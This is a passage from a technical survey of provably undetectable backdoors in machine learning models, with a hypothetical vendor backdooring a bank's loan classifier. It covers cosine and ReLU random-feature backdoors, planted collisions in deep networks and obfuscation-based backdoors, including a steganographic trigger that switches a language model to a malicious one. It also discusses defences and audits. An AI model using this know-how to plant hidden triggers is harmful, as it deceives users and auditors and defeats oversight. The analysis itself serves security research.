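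Collins, Cumberland and Dunn (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine backdoor end to end with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for scientific computing, so planting it does not seem to require specialised cryptographic software. They also used statistical tests to compare the weights and outputs of clean and backdoored models. Such tests can expose a faulty implementation, but passing them adds little to the proof, because the main threat to the backdoor is a better lattice algorithm.

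### A version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for networks with hidden ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$. The network answers $+1$ if the average output of its $m$ hidden units exceeds a threshold. Snoogle picks a secret vector $\nu$ of length 1 with only $k$ non-zero coordinates, and draws Gaussian weights whose variance is $1+\theta$ along $\nu$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Recovering such a direction from samples is called sparse principal component analysis.

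To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input, for a suitable number $\lambda$. This spreads out the values $\langle g_i, x\rangle$. Since the units turn negative values into zero, a wider spread raises their average output and pushes it over the threshold. The backdoor can only turn $-1$ into $+1$, which is enough for Snoogle's loan customers.

The secrecy of these backdoors depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random graphs on $n$ nodes where a coin flip decides whether each pair is connected. Under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has added a group of mutually connected nodes to such a graph, if the group is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. This is an assumption about random instances, and it lacks the support from worst-case hardness that lattice problems have.

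The stated parameters seem to need a correction. Goldwasser and colleagues allow $k$ to be far below $\sqrt{d}$ while $\theta$ stays constant and $m$ is proportional to $d$. With a million input coordinates, a million hidden units, $\theta = 1$, and the secret spread evenly over 30 coordinates, the weights on those 30 have variance 1.033 instead of 1, with a sampling error of about 0.0014. An auditor would find the secret coordinates by computing the variance of the weights on each input coordinate. To prevent this, Snoogle must spread the secret over about $\sqrt{d}$ coordinates or more, or shrink $\theta$, which requires a larger $\lambda$.

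The key also gives its owner only a limited advantage, because anyone can raise the average by making the input longer. In an honest network the average is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. With $\theta = 1$ and an input of length 1, adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to the input raises the average from 0.40 to 0.89 without any key. Adding a vector of the same length along $\nu$ raises it to 1.20.

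### How much the cosine backdoor can do

The proof that activation works assumes that, for every valid input, the weighted sum differs from zero by at least $1/p(m)$ for some polynomial $p$. If the sum were closer to zero, the error $E$ could change its sign. The assumption is mild, because the classification of an input that close to the boundary is easy to change without a backdoor. The classifier also has no constant term. If the bank's version added one, activation would flip only the inputs whose weighted sum is larger in magnitude than the constant.

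The size of the activation is a more serious concern. Its length is 16, compared with 64 for an input with 4096 coordinates of typical size 1, but the similarity measured by the features drops below 1% at a distance of 0.5. A classifier that relies on this similarity can generalise only to inputs within a few tenths of its training examples. If someone without the key changes a single coordinate by 0.5, the new score is nearly unrelated to the old one, and a few random attempts should often be enough to flip the decision.

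Rescaling the data doesn't help Snoogle, because the key grows or shrinks with the distance at which similarity fades. If Snoogle shortened the key to that distance, the variance test would detect it. The key still has the advantage that it is certain to reverse the score at the first attempt, on every input with a margin, while leaving the classifier as confident as before.

Each sale also reveals the key, so a bank that obtains one application before and after activation can compute $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ for every hidden unit and prove the fraud. In an honest network, each result has a 2% chance of lying within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the chance that 100 results all do is about $10^{-170}$.

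Finally, the theorem covers a single hidden layer whose weights stay as the trainer sampled them. Developers normally use random weights only as a starting point and train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor can survive such training. Even without it, adding enough noise to the first-layer weights would blur the pancakes. Later constructions extend the approach to deep networks and hide sparse secrets in pretrained models.

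### Making the random numbers trustworthy

Making Snoogle publish its random numbers afterwards would not help the bank, because nobody can efficiently tell pancake samples from genuine Gaussian vectors. The bank needs to control where the numbers come from, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this.

The simplest defense is for the bank to supply the random numbers. This is easy for random features, because the bank can quickly draw the first layer and check that the finished model contains it. In a deep network, training overwrites the initial weights, so Snoogle would have to prove cryptographically that it started from the bank's numbers and carried out every later step correctly.

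Alternatively, Snoogle could draw the numbers and prove that it did so properly. It could plausibly do this by publishing a short seed from which a standard generator produces all the weights, so that the bank could recompute them. With a sound generator, Snoogle would have practically no chance of finding a seed that produces pancakes.

The third option is joint coin-flipping among several servers. Each server picks a random string and publishes a sealed commitment to it, which it cannot change later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them and add the strings. The sum is random as long as one server is honest, because the others had to commit before they could see its string. A dishonest server could refuse to open its commitment and force a new round, but this would hardly help Snoogle, since truly random coins almost never produce pancakes. The bank still has to find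 servers that would not all collude and get proof that Snoogle used the result.

Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that producing a proof of correct training takes considerably more work than the training itself, and they could only hope that the technology would mature. They considered it a more serious problem that such a proof does little for a bank that relies on Snoogle's expertise, because Snoogle could write the backdoor into the training procedure it proposes and then prove that it followed that procedure.

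## Backdoors in deep networks that leave no statistical trace

The cosine backdoor works only in networks with one hidden layer, and an auditor with unlimited computing time could find it. The 2026 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues works in networks with many layers, and an auditor has little chance of telling a backdoored network from an honest one, even with unlimited computing time. However, its key gives the owner a narrower power than the ability to flip a decision.

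### Different inputs, nearly the same output

The adversarial examples described so far are sensitivity-based, meaning that a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. In invariance-based adversarial examples, a large change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged.

A network $M$ turns $n$ whole numbers, such as the pixels of a scan, into a list of real numbers called an embedding. Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are $\delta$-colliding if $\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta$. Snoogle's backdoor key is a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding $z$ to the input. For every input $x$, $x$ and $x+z$ are $\delta$-colliding.

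Collisions matter because software often compares documents or faces by comparing their embeddings. If the bank treats two scans with nearly equal embeddings as the same document, Snoogle can alter a scan without the bank noticing.

However, Snoogle has little control over the alteration. The key is random, so adding it to a scan produces speckle, and Snoogle cannot use it to make one customer's contract match another's or to turn a denied loan into an approved one. Changing every pixel by one step on a scale of 0 to 255 would also be invisible, and a good embedding should ignore such a change. To make a visible change, Snoogle can add a multiple $cz$ of the key, which increases the gap between the two embeddings by a factor of at most about $c$.

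### Total variation distance

Suppose honest training produces a model $A$ with probability density $p(A)$, and Snoogle's training produces it with density $q(A)$. The total variation distance between the two is

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \frac12 \int |p(A) - q(A)|\, dA.$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible auditor guesses correctly 55% of the time if clean and backdoored models are equally likely.

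Further processing cannot increase this distance. If two first layers are close in distribution, the networks that the same training procedure builds on them are also close, as is anything the bank measures. For example, if honest networks are 99% accurate, the backdoored ones are at least $99\% - d_{TV}$ accurate.

The distance also doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. A fast lattice algorithm would expose the cosine backdoor but not this one, though it would let other people find collisions too.

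### Balancing a random matrix

The network's first layer multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$ and the entries are independent standard Gaussians. By a 1984 result of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, such a matrix roughly preserves the distances between points in any fixed set that is not too large, which makes it useful for compressing data.

The guarantee fails for points that someone chooses after seeing the matrix. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) points out that linear algebra can be used to quickly find non-zero vectors that $A$ sends exactly to zero. But these vectors generally have fractional entries, and once they are rounded to whole numbers of limited size, $A$ no longer sends them to zero.

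Snoogle therefore needs a vector of signs $z$ for which every entry of $Az$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value, with $\kappa$ very small. When $A has one row, this is the number balancing problem of choosing a plus or minus sign for each of $n$ random numbers so that their total is close to zero. When $A$ has several rows, the same signs must balance every row at once, which is the symmetric binary perceptron problem.

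A simple count shows how small $\kappa$ can be. For a fixed $z$, each entry of $Az$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so it lands in the allowed window with probability about $0.8\kappa$. Among the $2^n$ sign vectors, the expected number of solutions is therefore about

$$2^n (0.8\kappa)^m,$$

which falls to 1 when $\kappa \approx 1.25 \cdot 2^{-n/m}$.

An expected count of solutions above 1 does not guarantee that a typical matrix has one. In *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019) studied the case where $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, but could not show that solutions exist with probability close to 1 whenever the count predicts them. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that they do. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*,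 Perkins and Xu (2021) reached the same threshold under an analytical assumption, which Abbe and colleagues then verified.

Finding the solutions is much harder. With a million inputs and a thousand rows, solutions exist for $\kappa$ near $2^{-1000}$. The best efficient method known, due to Bansal and Spencer, reaches only $\kappa$ of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, or 0.03. It goes through the columns one at a time and picks signs that keep the running total short.

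### Planting a solution

Snoogle avoids the search by choosing the solution first and then drawing a matrix to fit it:

1. Draw $z$ uniformly from all sign vectors.
2. For each row $i$, draw a number $b_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with variance $n$, restricted to values of size at most $\kappa\sqrt n$.
3. Draw the row $a_i$ from the standard Gaussian distribution, conditioned on $\langle a_i, z\rangle = b_i$.

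The third step is equivalent to taking an honest Gaussian row and shifting it along $z$ until its inner product with $z$ equals $b_i$. This changes each weight by only about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.001 for a million inputs, while the weights have standard deviation 1.

The resulting matrix looks Gaussian, but its distribution is slightly off. A matrix with many solutions can arise from many choices of $z$, so Snoogle draws it more often than an honest trainer would. If $N(A)$ is the number of solutions, the planted density is exactly the Gaussian density multiplied by $N(A)/\mathbb E[N]$. It follows that

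$$d_{TV} = \frac12\, \mathbb E\left|\frac{N}{\mathbb E[N]} - 1\right| \le \frac12 \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2} - 1},$$

where the expectations are over honest matrices. The backdoor is therefore well hidden if nearly all honest matrices have about the same number of solutions. Some older cryptographic constructions get this for free from algebraic symmetry. A matrix of real numbers has no such symmetry, so Bogdanov and colleagues had to estimate how much $N$ varies.

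The term $\mathbb E[N^2]$ counts pairs of solutions. If two sign vectors $x$ and $y$ have overlap $\rho = \langle x,y\rangle/n$, then conditioning on $x$ being a solution raises the probability that $y$ is one by a factor of at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$. For a typical pair, $\rho^2$ is about $1/n$, so the factor is about $1 + m/(2n)$. Nearby pairs are much more correlated, but there are too few of them to matter as long as $\kappa$ is a suitable constant multiple of $2^{-n/m}$. The distance is therefore of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

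This also explains why an auditor can gain a small advantage from the overall size of the weights. Planting the backdoor nearly removes one of the $n$ directions in which each row can vary, which lowers the expected sum of squared weights from $mn$ to about $mn - m$. The sum normally fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2mn}$, so the drop is about $\sqrt{m/(2n)}$ times the usual fluctuation.

The distance vanishes only if $m/n$ goes to zero. When $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the ratio $N/\mathbb E[N]$ still fluctuates no matter how large the matrix gets. For matrices of random signs, Abbe and colleagues showed that this ratio tends to a lognormal distribution. They also proved a weaker form of closeness called contiguity, which means that any event whose probability goes to zero for honest matrices also has probability going to zero for planted ones. A test that almost never raises a false alarm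 would then almost never catch Snoogle, but a test with more false alarms could keep a fixed advantage.

### From the first layer to a deep network

Write the network as $M(x) = g(Ax)$, where $g$ stands for all the later layers. Since $A(x+z) = Ax + Az$ and $Az$ is tiny, $g$ receives almost the same vector for both inputs. The theorem requires constants $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ for which

$$\alpha'\|u-v\| \le \|g(u) - g(v)\| \le \beta'\|u-v\|$$

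for all $u$ and $v$. Functions with this property are called bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound means that Snoogle's collision survives the later layers. The lower bound prevents those layers from creating new collisions that anyone could find, so an outsider who finds a collision in $M$ must have found one in $A$.

The theorem for deep networks covers networks that meet four conditions:

- The first layer is a Gaussian matrix that training leaves unchanged. Its output size $m$ grows at least as fast as some power of $n$, but more slowly than $n$.
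- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.
- Every activation function is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, often 0.01.
- The later weight matrices never reduce the number of dimensions, and none stretches one direction more than $\gamma$ times as much as another.

Any efficient training procedure qualifies if it always produces such a network, regardless of its training data or how it updates the later layers. Snoogle changes only the random numbers in the first layer.

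These conditions exclude most networks in use, because those networks train their first layer. They also exclude ordinary ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, and classifiers that reduce a wide layer to ten class scores. The bank could still put a classifier on top of the embedding, and Snoogle's colliding inputs would usually get the same label. But that would be unremarkable, since any two approved loans share a label.

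Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of the backdoor by comparing the smallest gap an efficient outsider can achieve with the largest gap left by the key. For a network with $d$ layers, this ratio is at least of order

$$\frac{\alpha^d\, 2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\, \gamma^{d-1}}$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$. A value above 1 means that the key gives its owner a power nobody else has. By this measure, the key to the 2022 cosine backdoor scores below 1.

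Each leaky ReLU layer with $\alpha = 0.01$ can reduce the bound by a factor of 100, but the factor $2^{n/m}$ can offset many such reductions. With a million inputs, a thousand first-layer outputs, 32 layers and $\gamma = 1$, the bound is about $10^{232}$, ignoring constants and the $\varepsilon$. With 256 first-layer outputs and three layers, the bound exceeds 1 only if the first layer compresses its input about thirtyfold. The theorem also allows as many digits of precision as the calculation needs. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding would eliminate most of an advantage like $10^{232}$ in a real network.

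### Why others can't find collisions

If an outsider finds two colliding inputs, their difference is a non-zero vector of bounded whole numbers that $A$ maps almost to zero. The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given a random Gaussian $A$, can find such a vector with every entry of the product within $m^{-\varepsilon}$ of zero. The assumption holds if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

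The connection comes from Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*. Suppose someone has an efficient program for balancing random matrices, and we want to find short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. Let the columns of $B$ be the lattice vectors we already know, which form a basis:

1. Draw wide Gaussian vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, write each in coordinates relative to $B$, and keep only the fractional parts. If the Gaussians are wide enough, these fractions are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice.
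2. Give the matrix of fractions to the program, which returns signs $x_j$ that reduce it to a tiny vector $e$.
3. Compute $\sum_j x_j u_j - Be$. This is a lattice vector, because the parts we dropped in the first step were whole-number combinations of the basis.

The length of the sum of Gaussians doesn't depend on the basis, and $Be$ is short because $e$ is tiny. So if the known vectors are long, the result is shorter, and repeating the process produces even shorter vectors. The full proof also handles Gaussian matrices. It has no quantum step, unlike the original hardness proof for Gaussian pancakes.

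The outsider sees Snoogle's planted matrix, but the hardness result concerns honest ones. A total variation distance of a few per cent is too large to show that the outsider's chances are negligible, so Bogdanov and colleagues use the Rényi divergence $D_2 = \ln(\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2)$ instead. An outsider who succeeds with probability $P$ on planted matrices succeeds with probability at least $P^2/e^{D_2}$ on honest ones. Since $D_2$ is close to zero, a non-negligible $P$ would contradict the assumption.

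The lattice proof does not establish hardness all the way up to the values of $\kappa$ that known algorithms achieve. For inputs between $-B$ and $B$, where $B$ is now a whole number, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues prove hardness for $\kappa$ well below $1/(B\sqrt n)$, while their algorithms reach about $\sqrt{m/n}/B$. Between these values, their paper shows that the arrangement of the solutions defeats certain algorithms, including many that process one column at a time. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof also leaves open the case where $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$.

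### Experiments

As a proof of concept, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. A frozen first layer compressed each image's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a training penalty kept the later layers close to distance-preserving. A linear classifier on top of the embedding was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

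To make the alteration visible, they first made each picture greyer so that no pixel would go out of range, then added a scaled-up key. The greying reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to its altered copy's embedding than to that of another random boot.

The network is too small to illustrate the theorem. With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, solutions exist in honest matrices only down to $\kappa \approx 0.15$, while efficient methods reach values of order $\sqrt{m/n} \approx 0.57$. A statistically hidden backdoor could therefore be only a few times stronger than what an outsider might find. Bogdanov and colleagues report that other parameters can make the gap orders of magnitude smaller, but an auditor with unlimited time could then detect the backdoor. They did not calculate the total variation distance for these sizes.

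A second set of experiments tested how well existing algorithms find collisions in a single backdoored layer with 100 inputs. The algorithms searched for vectors with entries $-1$, 0 and 1. The table compares the size of $Az$ for the planted key with the best result from each of three methods, two of which had 100 attempts.

| Rows $m$ | Planted key | Shortest column | Column-by-column balancing | Rounding a vector that $A$ sends to zero |
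|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted key beats the best of these methods by a factor of 200 to 400 million. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly $10^9$.

They also tried LLL, the lattice algorithm that would break an error-free cosine backdoor. In tests with up to 50 inputs and $n = \frac{10}{3}m$, LLL failed to find the key as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. They expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices. That seems optimistic, because higher-precision arithmetic would reduce those errors and the experiments did not include the stronger block versions of LLL. A matrix with 100 columns is small by the standards of lattice cryptography.

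Every row of a backdoored 100-by-30 matrix passed a standard test of normality with a p-value above 0.1. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hidden, because the test examines only each row's skewness and tail weight. The planted key in these experiments was all ones, so adding up each row would have exposed it, although a random key would not be exposed this way.

These experiments also include backdoors that the statistical guarantee does not cover. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 rows, the smallest $\kappa$ for which honest matrices have solutions ranges from about 0.001 to 0.12. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors with much smaller $\kappa$ are statistically detectable. They consider it plausible that no efficient test can find them, but leave the question open.

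### Honest networks contain collisions too

Within the range of the theorem, almost every honest network has collisions as strong as Snoogle's. An auditor with unlimited time could check whether any sign vector balances the first layer to within $\kappa\sqrt n$. Every planted matrix would pass. If honest matrices failed with probability $r$, the check would distinguish them from planted ones with advantage $r$, so $r$ can be no larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions.

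There are usually many such vectors. If $\kappa$ is twice the value at which the expected count falls to 1, a matrix with a thousand rows has about $2^{1000}$ such vectors on average. Given the finished matrix, each is equally likely to be Snoogle's key, so even an auditor who listed them all could not tell which one Snoogle had planted.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer who has planted a solution $z$ could use it to prove that a model is theirs. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the all-zero input and $z$ have nearly the same embedding. Since nobody else could have found such a vector efficiently, this is good evidence of who trained the model. Revealing $z$ works only once, because everyone then knows it, but the trainer could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they know $z$ without revealing it.

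As with the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees both an original input and the altered version that activates the backdoor learns the key, or a multiple of it, and has evidence that someone planted the backdoor.

### What a purifier would have to destroy

A purifier only has to make Snoogle's key useless, by changing the first layer so that $Az$ is no longer tiny. It can't be expected to remove every collision, since honest networks have them too. The new first layer will almost certainly have strong collisions of its own, but Snoogle won't know them.

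Retraining only the later layers doesn't remove the backdoor, because the first layer has already made $x$ and $x+z$ almost indistinguishable. The later layers would have to magnify the remaining difference by a factor of around $2^{n/m}$ to separate them. Adding the same random noise to both inputs doesn't help either, because the noise cancels in the difference between their first-layer outputs. Adding independent noise to the first-layer weights would disrupt the key, but this is practical only if the later layers can tolerate the noise.

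Prevention is easier, because the bank can supply the first layer itself, as it can with random features. Snoogle would then have to find a collision in a matrix it didn't choose, which is as hard for Snoogle as for anyone else.

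## Backdoors hidden by program obfuscation, and cryptographic circuits in language models

The signature backdoor works in any classifier, but someone who reads the weights can find the verifier. Snoogle could try to prevent this by obfuscating the network, which means scrambling it until nobody can make out its parts. Kalavasis and colleagues proved in 2024 that a strong cryptographic form of obfuscation hides such a backdoor from an auditor who has all the weights, provided that honest sellers obfuscate their networks too.

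### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. Ideally, having the rewritten code would be no more useful than being able to run it. Cryptographers have known since 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, so they work with a weaker notion called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to Boolean circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates. An efficient randomised algorithm $\mathsf{iO}$ is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

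- $\mathsf{iO}(C)$ gives the same output as $C$ on every input.
- If $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and give the same output on every input, every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling $\mathsf{iO}(C_0)$ from $\mathsf{iO}(C_1)$.

For example, one programmer might compute $ab + ac$ and another $a(b+c)$. If both pad their circuits to the same size and obfuscate them, nobody can efficiently tell who used which formula. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from assumptions that most cryptographers find plausible.

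In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without ruining the classifier, but they judged the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) too weak for white-box undetectability. They did not elaborate, but there are two clear obstacles. iO only covers programs that agree on every input, whereas a backdoored classifier and a clean one disagree on triggering inputs. An auditor can also easily tell an obfuscated network from an ordinary one without knowing anything about backdoors.

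### A branch that might never run

Kalavasis and colleagues get around the disagreement on triggering inputs with a pseudorandom generator. This is a function $G$ that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist.

Snoogle trains a network as usual and compiles it into a Boolean circuit $C$. It divides the input bits into a main part $w$, a slot $p$ for a seed and a slot $\sigma$ for a signature. It then picks a secret random seed $s^*$, sets $r = G(s^*)$, and builds

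$$\tilde C(w,p,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \hat C(w) & \text{if } G(p) = r \text{ and } \mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, w, \sigma) \text{ accepts,}\\ C(w,p,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat C$ can be any circuit. For the loan classifier, it returns an approval. Finally, Snoogle obfuscates $\tilde C$ and turns the result back into a neural network.

The proof that the backdoor is hidden starts from the honest circuit and reaches Snoogle's in two steps, neither of which an efficient auditor can notice:

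1. Replace $\mathsf{iO}(C)$ with an obfuscated version of $\tilde C$ in which $r$ is a truly random string. The generator has at most $2^\lambda$ outputs among $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\lambda}$ no seed produces $r$. The extra branch then never runs, the two circuits agree on every input, and iO makes them indistinguishable.
2. Replace the random $r$ with $G(s^*)$. An auditor who noticed this change could serve as a test for telling the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts its security.

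With $\lambda = 128$, the chance that some seed does produce the random string in the first step is below $10^{-38}$.

A signature check alone would not allow this argument, because valid signatures exist and so some input could always make the branch run. Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why Snoogle can't guard the branch with an arbitrary hard logic puzzle that is solvable in the dishonest case and unsolvable in the honest one. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves every such puzzle, but for any particular puzzle, there is a possible auditor with the solution written into its code. The proof therefore requires puzzles that are hard when drawn at random, which the generator provides.

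The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Every triggering input contains the same seed, so a customer who buys one such input could learn the seed, but they would still need a signature on their own application. Kalavasis and colleagues write that obfuscation is also essential here, because an inspector could otherwise read the signing key. This seems to be a mistake, since the circuit contains only the verification key, and the 2022 signature backdoor is non-replicable without obfuscation.

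### The honest model must be obfuscated too

The theorem compares Snoogle's network with the output of what Kalavasis and colleagues call the honest obfuscated pipeline. In this pipeline, an honest seller trains a network by any method, compiles it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Snoogle does the same, but adds the branch just before obfuscating. No efficient auditor can tell the two final networks apart, even with access to every weight.

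The theorem does not guarantee that Snoogle's network resembles the one that came out of training, which is how the construction gets around the fact that obfuscation is conspicuous. If honest sellers deliver ordinary trained networks, the bank can therefore avoid this backdoor by rejecting anything that looks obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for every training procedure. For instance, if training involved no randomness, an auditor with the data could rerun it and compare the weights.

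They argue that honest sellers have good reasons to obfuscate, since a network's weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. They compare obfuscation to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. The motive is reasonable, but obfuscation also removes most of the benefit of having the weights, because the auditor formally has white-box access but the weights are designed to reveal little beyond the model's answers.

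The honest pipeline also needs a padding step, which its published description omits. Because iO covers only circuits of equal size, honest sellers must add idle gates until their circuits are as large as a backdoored one. Otherwise, a bank that knew the architecture could calculate the expected size of the honest circuit and check whether the one it received was larger. Padding is easy to add, but the bank would have to accept a standard that leaves room for a backdoor in every model.

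### Hiding the trigger in the low-order bits

When Snoogle compiles the network into a circuit, it has to fix the precision of the inputs. Each coordinate is a number between 0 and 1, and the circuit reads its first $k$ binary digits. If the network's output changes by at most $L$ times as much as its input, dropping the remaining digits changes the output by at most $L/2^k$.

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle keeps the first $k'$ digits of every coordinate unchanged and signs them. It then writes the seed and the signature into the remaining digits, so no coordinate changes by more than $2^{-k'}$. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image, a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bit of 640 of the 784 pixels. Each of those pixels would change by at most one grey level out of 255. Nobody would see the change, but a bank that rounded its inputs would erase the seed and signature.

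Converting the circuit back into a network is harder, because ReLU networks are continuous and binary digits are not. Increasing a number from just below one half to one half makes its first binary digit jump from 0 to 1. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a trick from earlier work on the complexity of gradient descent. For an input with $n$ coordinates, the network makes $2n+1$ copies of the input, each shifted by a slightly different amount, runs the circuit on all of them and returns the median answer. Each coordinate can be too close to a jump in at most one copy, so the network reads at least $n+1$ copies correctly. For the 784-pixel image, the network would contain 1,569 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

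The published proof that activation survives this conversion has a gap. It assumes the circuit gives nearly the same answer on neighbouring inputs, but changing one bit of a valid signature normally switches the backdoor off. Activation still works, because Snoogle can choose a triggering input with exactly $k$ digits per coordinate. The shifts are too small to change any of those digits, so at most the unshifted copy is misread. The gap doesn't affect undetectability, since honest sellers and Snoogle use the same conversion.

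### A definition for language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Text has no low-order digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume two functions, which we call *Hide* and *Reveal*. *Hide* takes a prompt $t$ and a secret string $m$ and returns an altered prompt, and *Reveal* recovers $m$ from it.

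A backdoored language model $\tilde f$ then combines an honest model $f$ and a malicious model $\hat f$:

$$\tilde f(t) \approx \begin{cases} \hat f(t) & \text{if } \mathit{Reveal}(t) \text{ satisfies a secret condition,}\\ f(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In their construction, the condition is met when the generator maps the revealed string to $r$. Snoogle compiles both models into one circuit, obfuscates it, and converts it back into a language model. The same proof shows that no efficient auditor can distinguish the result from an honestly obfuscated language model.

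This version has no signature. With numerical inputs, Snoogle can sign the high-order digits and write the signature into the others, but hiding a message in text changes the words Snoogle would need to sign. Without a signature, anyone who sees a triggering prompt and knows how to apply *Reveal* can reuse the seed. Kalavasis and colleagues left open how to define and achieve non-replicability for language models.

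The definition of *Hide* requires only that the message can be recovered, not that the altered prompt keeps its meaning or looks innocent. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a triggering prompt would escape notice. The paper's example encodes each bit by whether a word contains a common typo. A random 128-bit seed would require about 64 typos in a single prompt, which most readers would notice. Better steganographic methods exist. The theorem also covers only one prediction at a time. For the malicious model to write a whole answer, *Reveal* must keep finding the seed as the model's own words are added to the prompt.

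### What obfuscation costs

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that iO "remains far from practical". One common way to build iO starts from functional encryption, where a special key lets its holder learn the output of one chosen function on encrypted data and nothing else. Turning functional encryption into an obfuscator has required running the encryption algorithm inside itself once for every input bit.

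Suegami and colleagues replace that recursion with matrix multiplications and estimate that this makes that part of the work at least $2^{118}$ times faster. It would then take less than $10^{-31}$ per cent of the total time needed to run the obfuscated program. Even if that part took only a nanosecond, a single run would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds, or about 30 million billion years.

Researchers have implemented parts of the scheme in small experiments. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from a cryptography podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit has four input bits, a 16-row table could replace it. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, said that the code at that time encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, supported only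 linear operations in one central step, and used parameters that might be too optimistic for security. If the newsletter's figures come from similar code, a complete version would need more computing resources.

*Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind this work, set a goal of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. A classifier for 28 by 28 images with 8 bits per pixel takes 6,272 input bits.

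The overhead could fall sharply if most of the computation took place outside the obfuscated program. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) propose this for blockchain applications, with one obfuscated circuit serving every application while other cryptographic tools process the encrypted data. They regard the remaining obstacles as concrete engineering problems, provided that their lattice assumptions hold. In principle, a seller could run a neural network the same way, though even computing on encrypted data has a large overhead. The assumptions are also a weakness. Diamond iO needs a new one, all-product LWE. Suegami also acknowledges attacks on close relatives of another assumption it uses, although he proposes ways to avoid them.

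The bank would notice that it had bought an obfuscated network, because it would receive a huge, very slow simulation of logic gates instead of the architecture it ordered. Nobody could reuse parts of such a network for other tasks. Kalavasis and colleagues count this as an advantage for sellers, but it would also make repairs harder. The bank couldn't find the branch and remove it, and fine-tuning thousands of simulated gates would probably break the model before improving it. The bank could still change the inputs or combine the model's answers to several queries.

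Kalavasis and colleagues suggest replacing iO with the informal obfuscation methods that software companies already use. This would take far less computation, but the backdoor would no longer be provably undetectable, and an auditor might well find it.

### Backdoors that nobody can trigger without the key

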